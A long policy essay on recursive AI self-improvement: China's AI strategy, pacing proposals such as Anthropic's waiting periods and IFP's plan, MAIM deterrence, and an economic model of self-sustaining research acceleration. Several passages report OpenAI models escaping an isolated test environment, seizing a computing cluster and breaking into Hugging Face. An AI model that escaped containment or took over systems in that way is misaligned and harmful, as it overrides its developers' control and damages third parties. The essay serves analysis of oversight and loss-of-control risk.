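China's policy fits the case for adoption fairly well. Sui's *Seizing the Historic Opportunity of AI Development* (2026), an article in the state newspaper *Guangming Daily*, traces the policy to 2015, when the State Council listed AI among the tasks of its "Internet Plus" programme. A national AI plan followed in 2017. At the end of 2024, the Communist Party's annual economic conference called for an "AI Plus" initiative, which means applying AI in manufacturing, medicine and other fields.

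The State Council's August 2025 guidelines for the initiative call for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The guidelines cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Their numerical targets are for adoption, and none requires China to have the world's best model by a given date.

Sui writes that by 2025 China had more than 6,200 AI companies and a core AI industry worth over 1.2 trillion yuan. It had also built more than 35,000 smart factories at the basic level of an official scale, 8,200 at the advanced level, about 500 at the level above that, and 15 at the top. These figures are better evidence of the government's priorities than of its results, because a factory can meet the official criteria without producing much more than before, and at least seven in ten of the listed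 factories are at the lowest level.

Chinese officials and scholars also argue that using AI helps develop it. In *The Stronger AI Gets, the More We Need What?* (2026), published by the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts*, Yang Jianlei argues that China's millions of manufacturers are a testing ground where AI gets smarter the more people use it, and that practical problems on the factory floor then drive improvements in algorithms and chips. Like recursive self-improvement, this is a feedback loop, but it runs through the whole economy rather than a laboratory. If this is right, a country doesn't have to choose between developing AI and deploying it, because deployment supplies the data and problems that the next model learns from.

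Open-weight models are the other part of the approach. Leading Chinese developers publish many of their models' parameters for anyone to download, which spreads the models quickly at home and abroad. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares this to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", with China winning over developers and poorer countries at the edges while American companies guard the centre. Chinese President Xi Jinping has endorsed openness in general terms. In a July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference, quoted in *Building a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (Yang, 2026), he encouraged open source, sharing and the use of AI in many settings.

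The official press also presents open models as safer. *Mastering the Swift Horse of AI* (Meng, 2026), a commentary in *People's Daily*, recounts how some OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment that summer and broke into the infrastructure of an open-source AI platform. Safeguards prevented several closed models from helping to analyse the attack code, so the platform's engineers finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model run on their own machines. The story supports Beijing's case for open models, but the same lack of restrictions would be just as useful to an attacker.

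Openness makes the most sense for a country that is behind. A follower has little to lose from publishing a model that isn't the best, and gains users, goodwill and outside improvements. If China took the lead, Whitfill's argument would apply to it, and American companies could build on each Chinese release. Chinese developers would then have the same reasons for secrecy that American ones have now.

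Not all Chinese writers regard following as a clever strategy. Yang Jianlei lists foreign control of high-end training chips and the dominance of foreign software among China's weaknesses, but worries more about a habit of "follow-style innovation", which is good at engineering but weak at new paradigms. Yang wants China to lead rather than follow. China therefore follows partly because it has had to, and its government may stop when it gets the chance.

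### Does China believe in self-improving AI?

Many Western accounts of China's strategy also claim that its leaders doubt recursive self-improvement. According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects its models to be one to two years behind for about a decade while it catches up in chips, and in the meantime it puts its weaker AI into robots, drones and factories. The essay argues that Chinese leaders can be relaxed about this gap only because they "don't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence", with Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as a notable exception.

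For companies and researchers, that claim was wrong by the end of 2026. Zhipu and Tencent, among others, had made public statements about self-improvement. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported in November that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), calls RSI a critical pathway to AGI and warns that it will create new risks for human oversight. Two months earlier, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies had published "The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement". The report had 35 authors and laid out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). CNA also covered it in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

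Some laboratories had started earlier without using the term. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a system from the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute that fed records of its own work back into training and found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian doesn't think either organisation was hiding anything by not mentioning RSI. Automating research saves money whatever a company believes about AGI, so an analyst who searches Chinese documents for Silicon Valley's terms will miss a lot of the activity.

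Chip shortages give Chinese researchers another reason to automate. Huawei's Ascend chips need their own carefully written low-level code, and Chinese programmers have had less time to write it than Nvidia's users have had to write theirs. AscendGYM, a Chinese benchmark, makes it easier to get AI to write that code. Clark writes in *Import AI 482* that it helps China do "its own form of RSI". AI that makes domestic chips run faster would ease the shortage that holds Chinese developers back.

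Many Chinese scientists have a different loop in mind from the one at Anthropic or OpenAI. According to Qian, they think human-level AI will have to learn from the physical world. In their loop, a model takes in images, sound and text, predicts what will happen if it acts, acts through a robot, and learns from the result. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that a self-improvement loop can't work on fixed data alone, because such data contains only what people have already expressed. A loop that runs through the physical world would be slower than one made of software. It would also favour a country with many factories and robots but too few advanced chips, which makes the theory suspiciously convenient for China. Qian makes the same point about the American preference for a loop that needs mostly chips and code.

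The state's position is less clear. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore pathways" to AGI and treats it separately from general-purpose models, but the plan's summary doesn't mention AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it matters most. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi. On the other side are figures like Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who says China should use AI on practical development problems and contrasts this with America's interest in AGI.

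Official writers do worry about falling behind. In *Let the Swift Horse of AI Run Fast and Steadily*, published in *People's Daily*, Chen and Li (2026) wrote that AI competition increasingly looks like "winner takes all" and that being one step slow could leave a country on the defensive. Their argument resembles the American case for racing, but the mechanism they describe is ecosystems of developers and users that lock in once they form, as happened with computer operating systems. They recommend more innovation and more AI Plus, which a country can pursue without ever building an AI that designs its successor.

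The article in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026 went further, raising the possibility of AI developing goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion". According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called its language on existential risk the strongest yet in such an authoritative outlet. The article's term for the explosion, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Some readers may also take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The idea wasn't entirely new to the Party press. In February, *People's Daily* had interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about superintelligence, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran the interview in English under the heading "Better slow than sorry".

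The record of 2026 supports a narrower claim than the Western one. Chinese companies and scientists believe in self-improving AI and are working on it, and the leadership has heard of the idea, but the government hasn't organised its policy around building it first. The Wire China warns against reading Beijing's focus on deployment as proof that China doesn't take AGI seriously. It would also be a mistake to treat a few speeches and one journal article as a national programme. A large and sudden transfer of chips from commercial services to state-directed AI research would be much stronger evidence of one.

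The policy could also change quickly. A speaker in ChinaTalk's July 2026 podcast discussion *Kimi and Xi* thought the Chinese government saw AI as a normal technology to make cheap and export. The speaker said this view might be right or "three months away from being spectacularly wrong", but didn't doubt that Beijing could adjust once something frightened it enough.

### A technology that does research

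Diffusion theory is based on technologies that could not invent anything. They did have feedback loops. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and machine tools made better machine tools. But a person had to think of each improvement, and there were only so many inventors. An AI that does its own research would remove that limit. It might also shorten the delay on which the theory depends, because capable AI agents could relieve shortages like that of the engineers who could adapt electricity to each factory. The agents would still have to wait for new buildings, permits and machinery.

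In a simple model, wider adoption can make up for weaker AI, but only up to a point. Suppose a country's gain from AI is the share of its economy that uses AI multiplied by the gain from each use. If the leader uses AI in 20% of its economy and gains 30% where it uses it, its total gain is 6%. A follower whose weaker AI gives a gain of only 20%, but is used in half its economy, gains 10%. The follower's share can't exceed 100%, so its adoption advantage over a leader that stays at 20% can't exceed fivefold, while the gain from each use has no such limit. Once the leader's AI is worth more than five times as much per use as the follower's, the leader comes out ahead even if the follower uses AI throughout its economy.

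Nobody knows whether better AI would raise the gain that much. Effective compute can grow ninefold without making a hospital nine times as productive, and many tasks may hardly benefit from a smarter model once the existing one is good enough. But the calculation does show that supporters of diffusion have to assume a model's value in use grows fairly slowly compared with its capability. That was true of electricity, since a better generator made power cheaper but didn't regularly open up new uses.

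The leader can also decline to share. If GPT-8 is the best tool for building GPT-9, OpenAI has an obvious reason to use it internally and sell something weaker, and companies already keep some models internal for a while. The follower would then deploy and distill models from an earlier stage of the loop. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that a Chinese lead in robots and drones would no longer look impressive if American models passed the threshold of superintelligence while Chinese models were still approaching it.

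A company that sells only its second-best model gives up revenue and invites competitors to sell something better. When several companies are near the frontier, at least one will usually sell its best model to win customers. The follower's position is weakest if all of them withhold their best models together, or if a government orders them to.

A country could hedge by spreading AI widely while keeping a few laboratories close enough to the frontier to switch course. China does roughly this. The hedge works only if the government notices in time that AI progress is accelerating and can get the chips it needs to respond. Chips take years to manufacture in quantity, and the first months of an acceleration might happen in secret inside a foreign company.

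## The case for restraint by agreement or deterrence

Advocates of racing and of following both mainly fear another country's lead. A third group fears recursive self-improvement itself, whichever country pursues it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state racing for superiority endangers every country, including itself, if it loses control of its AI, and threatens its rivals' survival if it keeps control. Other governments therefore have a reason to want the project slowed in either case. The state running it does too, unless it is very confident that its engineers can keep the AI under control.

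Automated research could make a loss of control more likely. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects more harm if models improve much faster than the systems companies use to monitor them. Automation also takes people out of the research process, which removes some of the oversight. The OpenAI models that escaped from their test environment in July 2026 took over one of the company's computing clusters, broke into the platform Hugging Face, and had other outside targets. The incident is good evidence that companies can't always control the models they already have, but weak evidence that a self-improvement loop would end in catastrophe, because the damage was minimal.

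Supporters of restraint disagree about how to achieve it. Most want companies and governments to agree on limits, an idea that became known in 2026 as pacing. Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary restraint can't remove the military incentive to race, so they would rely on the threat of sabotage.

### The employees' letter

At the end of July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown yet, but wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

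IFP identifies three claims behind the request: frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would bring serious risks, and an option to pace is a good way to address them. The signers gave no specific evidence for any of the three. Their letter matters mainly because they work inside these companies and see models and research results long before outsiders do.

The companies were supportive in general terms. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes OpenAI's response, which accepted that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Days earlier, according to The AI Daily Brief, nearly every major technology company had signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI signed after a short delay, and Anthropic didn't sign. A company can support both letters, but they are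 in tension because nobody can take back an open-weight model if governments later decide that development has gone too fast.

Anthropic had called for restraint the month before, in the same June article that described how far it was from closing the loop, but it didn't offer to stop alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is", but it wouldn't start the wider deliberation that was missing. This explains why the employees wrote to a government and not to their own managers. A company that slows down alone bears the whole disadvantage, while everybody shares any gain in safety. Companies also can't simply agree among themselves to go slower, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

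### Keeping a lead and the option to cooperate

IFP used the letter as the starting point for a detailed plan. It concluded that empirical evidence supports claims of progress towards automated research, but that claims about the risks and the case for pacing rest more on qualitative argument. It still recommends preparing, partly because a frightened public might otherwise push politicians into crude measures such as a ban on data centres.

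Its version of pacing is conditional. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff out of that research and into other work, such as running existing models for customers, building new applications, or research that makes further automation safer. Total computing need not fall. The country would in effect shift from development to deployment for a while, which supporters of diffusion would want anyway. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, as long as leaps in dangerous capabilities didn't arrive every week or every day.

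Most of the 23 recommendations are preparations that would be useful even if the danger never appeared. IFP wants companies to publish information about how much of their research AI does. It also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Other measures would fund technology to verify compliance with an agreement, and better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

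IFP combines this with much of what the racers propose, including tighter chip controls and better protection of model weights, and would also ensure that data centres have enough electricity. Like the racers, it expects a longer lead to allow more time for safety, and it adds that the lead would give the United States more leverage over China. Meanwhile, it would have Washington use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth.

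The plan's two halves may be less compatible than IFP hopes. Ding's warning about Anthropic's paper applies here: tighter chip controls could make China less willing to cooperate on safety. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the Americans want time to make AI safe or time to get further ahead, since the same measures serve both purposes. The best argument for the plan is that keeping both options open has few drawbacks for now, but that argument weakens once the two governments have to negotiate actual limits.

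IFP also leaves the thresholds for later analysis, although they would determine how much the policy slows anything. Leicht (2026) complains more generally in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing is popular while "no one knows what that means". For Leicht, pacing means choosing a speed and adjusting it as security and institutions improve, unlike a pause, which halts progress and then has to restart it, possibly from a worse position.

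### Anthropic slows itself down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing role in building the next generation of AI. The second was the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, no better aligned but more capable, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

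Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners called for in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, researchers had models that misbehaved in interesting ways, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

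The September plan has three parts. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree, with government help, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first part.

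In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits.

The speed limit has to separate routine uses of AI in research, which nobody wants to ban, from a fully autonomous loop. Amodei would do this with a waiting period. A company could not use a significantly better model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could lengthen the wait.

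Anthropic adopted a weaker version, an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The company also delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and limited its own employees' use of one model.

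Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a sacrifice the pause was. A sceptical reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that a fake pause announced this publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower. The embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they are free to report what they find.

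Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they would change much. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank listens to its supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also observes that Anthropic hadn't postponed its IPO despite Amodei's worries, and concludes that the industry can't restrain itself. Amodei partly agrees, since he asks for legislation that would let the government block both releases and internal training. Until such a law passes, Anthropic can end its restraint whenever it likes.

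### Why a six-week delay may gain only three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Eli Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Amodei had called the same delay "very substantial".

The figures differ so much because a pretraining run is only one part of AI research. While the run waits, researchers and their AI agents keep testing new methods, mostly with the best model they already have. The run that starts in January can use what they learned since November, so it should produce a better model than the November run would have. The company's loss is the new model's help during those six weeks.

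A rough calculation, much simpler than the project's model, gives a similar answer. If the new model would make research 6% faster than the old one does, a 42-day delay in getting it would set research back by about 42 × 0.06 = 2.5 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set research back by weeks. Lifland thinks the published estimate is slightly too low, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

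Amodei was measuring the delay's effect on Anthropic's commercial lead. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a company that releases a product six weeks late can lose much of its commercial lead. But research continued during the delay, which helped protect Anthropic's technical position. If Lifland's estimate is about right, that research is why the delay gained so little time, and also why Anthropic gave up less of its technical position than six weeks would suggest. The delay's main value probably lies in the security work, which a forecast of when capabilities arrive doesn't measure.

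The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). Lifland's estimates are for two earlier milestones.

| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
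|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A 60-day wait can cause a total delay of more than 60 days because each late model delays its successors. But the wait adds much less than 60 days per model because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait does work similarly, because it slows progress only slightly when progress is moderate and more when acceleration becomes dangerous. If effective compute triples every year, the newest model has about 1.2 times the effective compute of one that is 60 days old. If it grows 81-fold a year, as in the earlier example of a fourfold acceleration, the newest model has about twice as much.

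Even so, Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. All these numbers come from one family of models with very wide uncertainty, and the longer waits depend on companies applying the rule to every small improvement from January 2027. A company could weaken the rule by arguing that its latest model isn't "significantly" better than the previous one.

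### Slower than Anthropic wants

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time the world needs. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says little in the November essay about agreements with other countries. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would have to be international. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

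*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) describes ways the US could start by limiting its own companies. One is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, during which companies could spend all their compute on serving customers. A looser version would reserve, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research done in public, leaving at most 5% for everything else. A third option would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which is much stricter than Amodei's wait.

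Their most ambitious option is a legal limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors. They give the example of less than 1% existential risk per month. A 1% monthly risk compounds to about 11% over a year, which suggests they think the present course is very dangerous. Nobody can measure such a risk to within a percentage point, and they admit the scheme would be vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

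These authors also answer the objection that slowing American companies would hand the lead to China. Chinese developers distill American models and may steal American methods, so weaker American models would leave them less to copy. This reverses the argument for following the frontier. If a follower depends on the leader, the leader can slow the follower by slowing down. But the size of this effect depends on how much China relies on American work. China would continue to make progress with its own chips, researchers and experiments, and the American lead would still shrink.

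Supporters of pacing also disagree about what to limit. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to caps on research compute but prefers to block models whose safeguards haven't kept up, because this rewards companies for building safer technology. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares blocking models on this basis to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure would probably approve models on weak arguments.

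In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo rate compute caps about as highly as long deployment lags, or slightly higher, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, but a lag does more good over the long run.

A company can pause without stopping forever or waiting for a law. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a conditional pause, in which one frontier lab stops capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if no other lab follows. This answers much of Anthropic's complaint that a lone pause only changes who is in front, because the lab risks a limited loss of time for a chance to change what the others do. The lab could instead promise to pause only after the others do, but Irving thinks companies are bad at acting on the ambiguous evidence such a promise would depend on.

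Some want governments to go much further. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring companies to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research but let people keep using today's safe systems. The agreement would rely heavily on verification because the two governments don't trust each other.

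### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Deterrence could restrain rivals even without an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under that doctrine, neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

Under MAIM, states use their intelligence services to watch for a rival's attempt to gain AI dominance, and let it be known that they would disrupt one. If the rival goes ahead anyway, they first degrade its AI training covertly, and could go on to physically damage data centres. Each government knows that the others would do this, so none makes the attempt. Ordinary AI use can continue, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to compete in it. States would strengthen their armed forces and economies with AI, make more chips at home, and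 keep chips and powerful models away from terrorists.

The Cold War comparison is only partly apt. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to act on an intelligence estimate before its rival has the decisive technology, which is closer to a preventive strike. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government may fear an emerging threat and still decide that attacking it is worse.

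"Superintelligence Strategy" maintains that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI powers, because sabotage is fairly easy and states that fear for their survival will consider it whether or not anyone recommends it. In the paper's view, governments can only choose between managing the threat and ending up in it by accident. That is a reasonable answer to people who dislike the whole idea, but it assumes that leaders believe a rival is close to a decisive advantage. By late 2026, the Chinese leadership had not clearly reached that view.

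### Where deterrence could fail

A threat works best when the other side knows what will trigger it. A nuclear test or an invasion is obvious, but research automation rises gradually, and every leading company already does some of it. A state that threatens sabotage over partial automation already has grounds to attack all of them, while one that waits for a fully autonomous loop may act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues propose escalation ladders that states communicate clearly in advance, so that each step brings a known and limited response. They also call setting these thresholds a "wicked" problem, one with no clean technical solution. A ladder helps a rival predict the response, but the two governments still have to agree on what counts as a step.

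States also have to detect a rival's progress. They can see new data centres but not better algorithms, and a company can move chips from customers to research without changing anything an outsider would notice. The workshop participants who thought a "major strategic surprise" possible had this sort of secrecy in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency into data centres, but a state that opens them to a rival has already accepted much of an arms control agreement. Espionage doesn't require the rival's consent, but it gives less certainty, and a government that overestimates its rival could sabotage a project that was no threat.

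A state that expects sabotage might spread its computing over many sites or keep copies of its models elsewhere. An attack would then only delay the project, and the state could resume with better protection. But a frontier project is hard to hide completely, because its experiments need huge numbers of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track where advanced chips are, mainly to keep them from terrorists, and such records would also make secret clusters harder to build. However, a rival has little reason to share its records with a state that is threatening to attack those chips.

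Escalation is the most serious danger. Physically damaging a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be an attack on that country, and its government might retaliate against more than computers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose placing AI infrastructure far from cities to limit casualties. Covert interference looks safer, but it sends a poor signal because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. At Anthropic, for example, a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of jobs. A government might therefore dismiss sabotage as a bug and not be deterred, or retaliate over a bug it mistook for sabotage.

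The balance may also shift as AI improves. A leader can use its best models to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems, so a follower might be able to disrupt the leader's project this year but not next. A follower that noticed this would have a reason to act early, while the evidence that the leader was seeking dominance was still weak.

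## Whether AI research by AI can sustain its own acceleration

How long a rival has to react and how much a leader gains by starting first depend on whether AI research can keep speeding up without extra people or chips. Economists have studied a general version of this problem for decades, which arises because each invention makes some later ones easier but also uses up an easy one. Cunningham and colleagues adapt the standard model to AI and derive a condition that a company could check against its own records.

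### The Jones model of research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones described technological progress as a stock of ideas and a flow of new ones. For AI, the stock is algorithmic efficiency, written A. An old model can serve as a yardstick. The training compute it takes to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so on that measure A rose 700-fold. The flow of improvements depends on the number of researchers, L, and on A itself. Toby Ord writes the model as

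dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

With staff and chips fixed, the long-run path depends on the total elasticity, which is the percentage by which the flow rises when the stock, A, rises by 1%. If it is below 1, the flow grows more slowly than the stock, and the growth rate falls toward zero. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the acceleration sustains itself. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

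| Total elasticity | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months.

In Jones's model the total elasticity is 1 − β, which is always below 1. Farming and semiconductors fit this well, because they have kept up steady progress only by employing more and more researchers. AI companies have also kept hiring, with staff at the frontier growing two- to threefold a year, so their record doesn't show what would happen if hiring stopped.

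### Adding AI to the model

AI gives A a second way to affect the flow, because better algorithms make a more capable model, which then does more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of each loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, then add the strengths to get the total.

Suppose the total elasticity is 0.4 without help from AI, and 1% more research effort produces 0.6% more improvements. If 1% better algorithms lead to 0.5% more research effort, the AI loop adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the total is 0.7 and progress still slows. If they lead to 1.2% more effort, the loop adds 0.72, so the total is 1.12 and progress accelerates.

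Rearranging the same condition gives a product of three terms:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth in efficiency that each 1% of growth in research effort produces over a long period of steady progress. It already includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find. In the example, it is 0.6 / (1 − 0.4) = 1. This form of the condition is convenient because two growth rates are enough to estimate the first term, without observing λ or β.

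### The estimate for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the first term, the return to research, by assuming that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year. They assume research effort has grown at the same rate, because staff and experimental compute have also grown roughly threefold a year. The return to research is then ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

The third term requires a unit of capability, which here is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI builds this index by combining results from many benchmarks on one scale. One point separates Claude Opus 4.7 from Opus 4.8. Across models, increasing training compute by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) is associated with a gain of about 6.5 points. If a better algorithm is worth as much as the compute it saves, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. If each point is treated as the same proportional step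 in capability, the third term is 6.5.

The second term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point of capability must make research about 15% more productive. Gaining a point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. The remaining ideas are then harder to find, so gaining the next point equally fast takes about 15% more research effort. If the new model raises research productivity by more than that, the next point comes sooner.

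Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point increase in a model's score has raised productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would have taken roughly a tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

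These numbers give a loop strength of about 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.6, which is too weak to sustain acceleration. If new staff and chips raise efficiency by 1%, the loop adds another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If the loop's strength stayed at 0.6, algorithmic progress would eventually be two and a half times as fast as without AI's help. Progress would still slow down if companies stopped adding people and chips.

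Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop has passed the threshold. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model and adds that a loop can pass the threshold before anybody notices an acceleration. A government could act too late if it waits for a visible jump in capability, but it would often be wrong if it treated every jump as the start of an explosion.

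The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the trend is upward. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped them. The figure for the most recent point may already be above 9%.

### How much the inputs could be off

The first term is the easiest to challenge. Published estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for everything that goes into a finished model. Genewein and colleagues cite about sixfold for modern models. The next table changes only this rate in the calibration.

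| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The 9% estimate is at the threshold at sixfold and above it at tenfold. So the finding that the loop is still too weak depends heavily on a number researchers disagree about.

An error in the estimate of research effort could have the opposite effect. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same progress implies a lower return to research and a higher threshold. Cunningham and colleagues kept the threefold figure because their efficiency estimate dates from 2024, before most of this growth, and because no company publishes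 how it divides its research budget.

There is almost no direct evidence on the second term. Survey respondents estimate how much AI helps in total, but the model depends on how much one more point of capability would add. The two figures also aren't quite comparable, since the fourfold figure comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points come from Opus 4.8.

The third term is the best measured, but it assumes that better algorithms can replace chips at every scale. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme case, a new method might be useful only in a run too big for the company's chips, and more such methods would not help until the company had more chips. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this limit might be avoidable, because companies may have found methods that suit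 large runs only because they expected to do large runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they would look for methods that improve small runs instead. Chinese companies, which are short of chips, already have that incentive.

### Eth and Davidson's assumption

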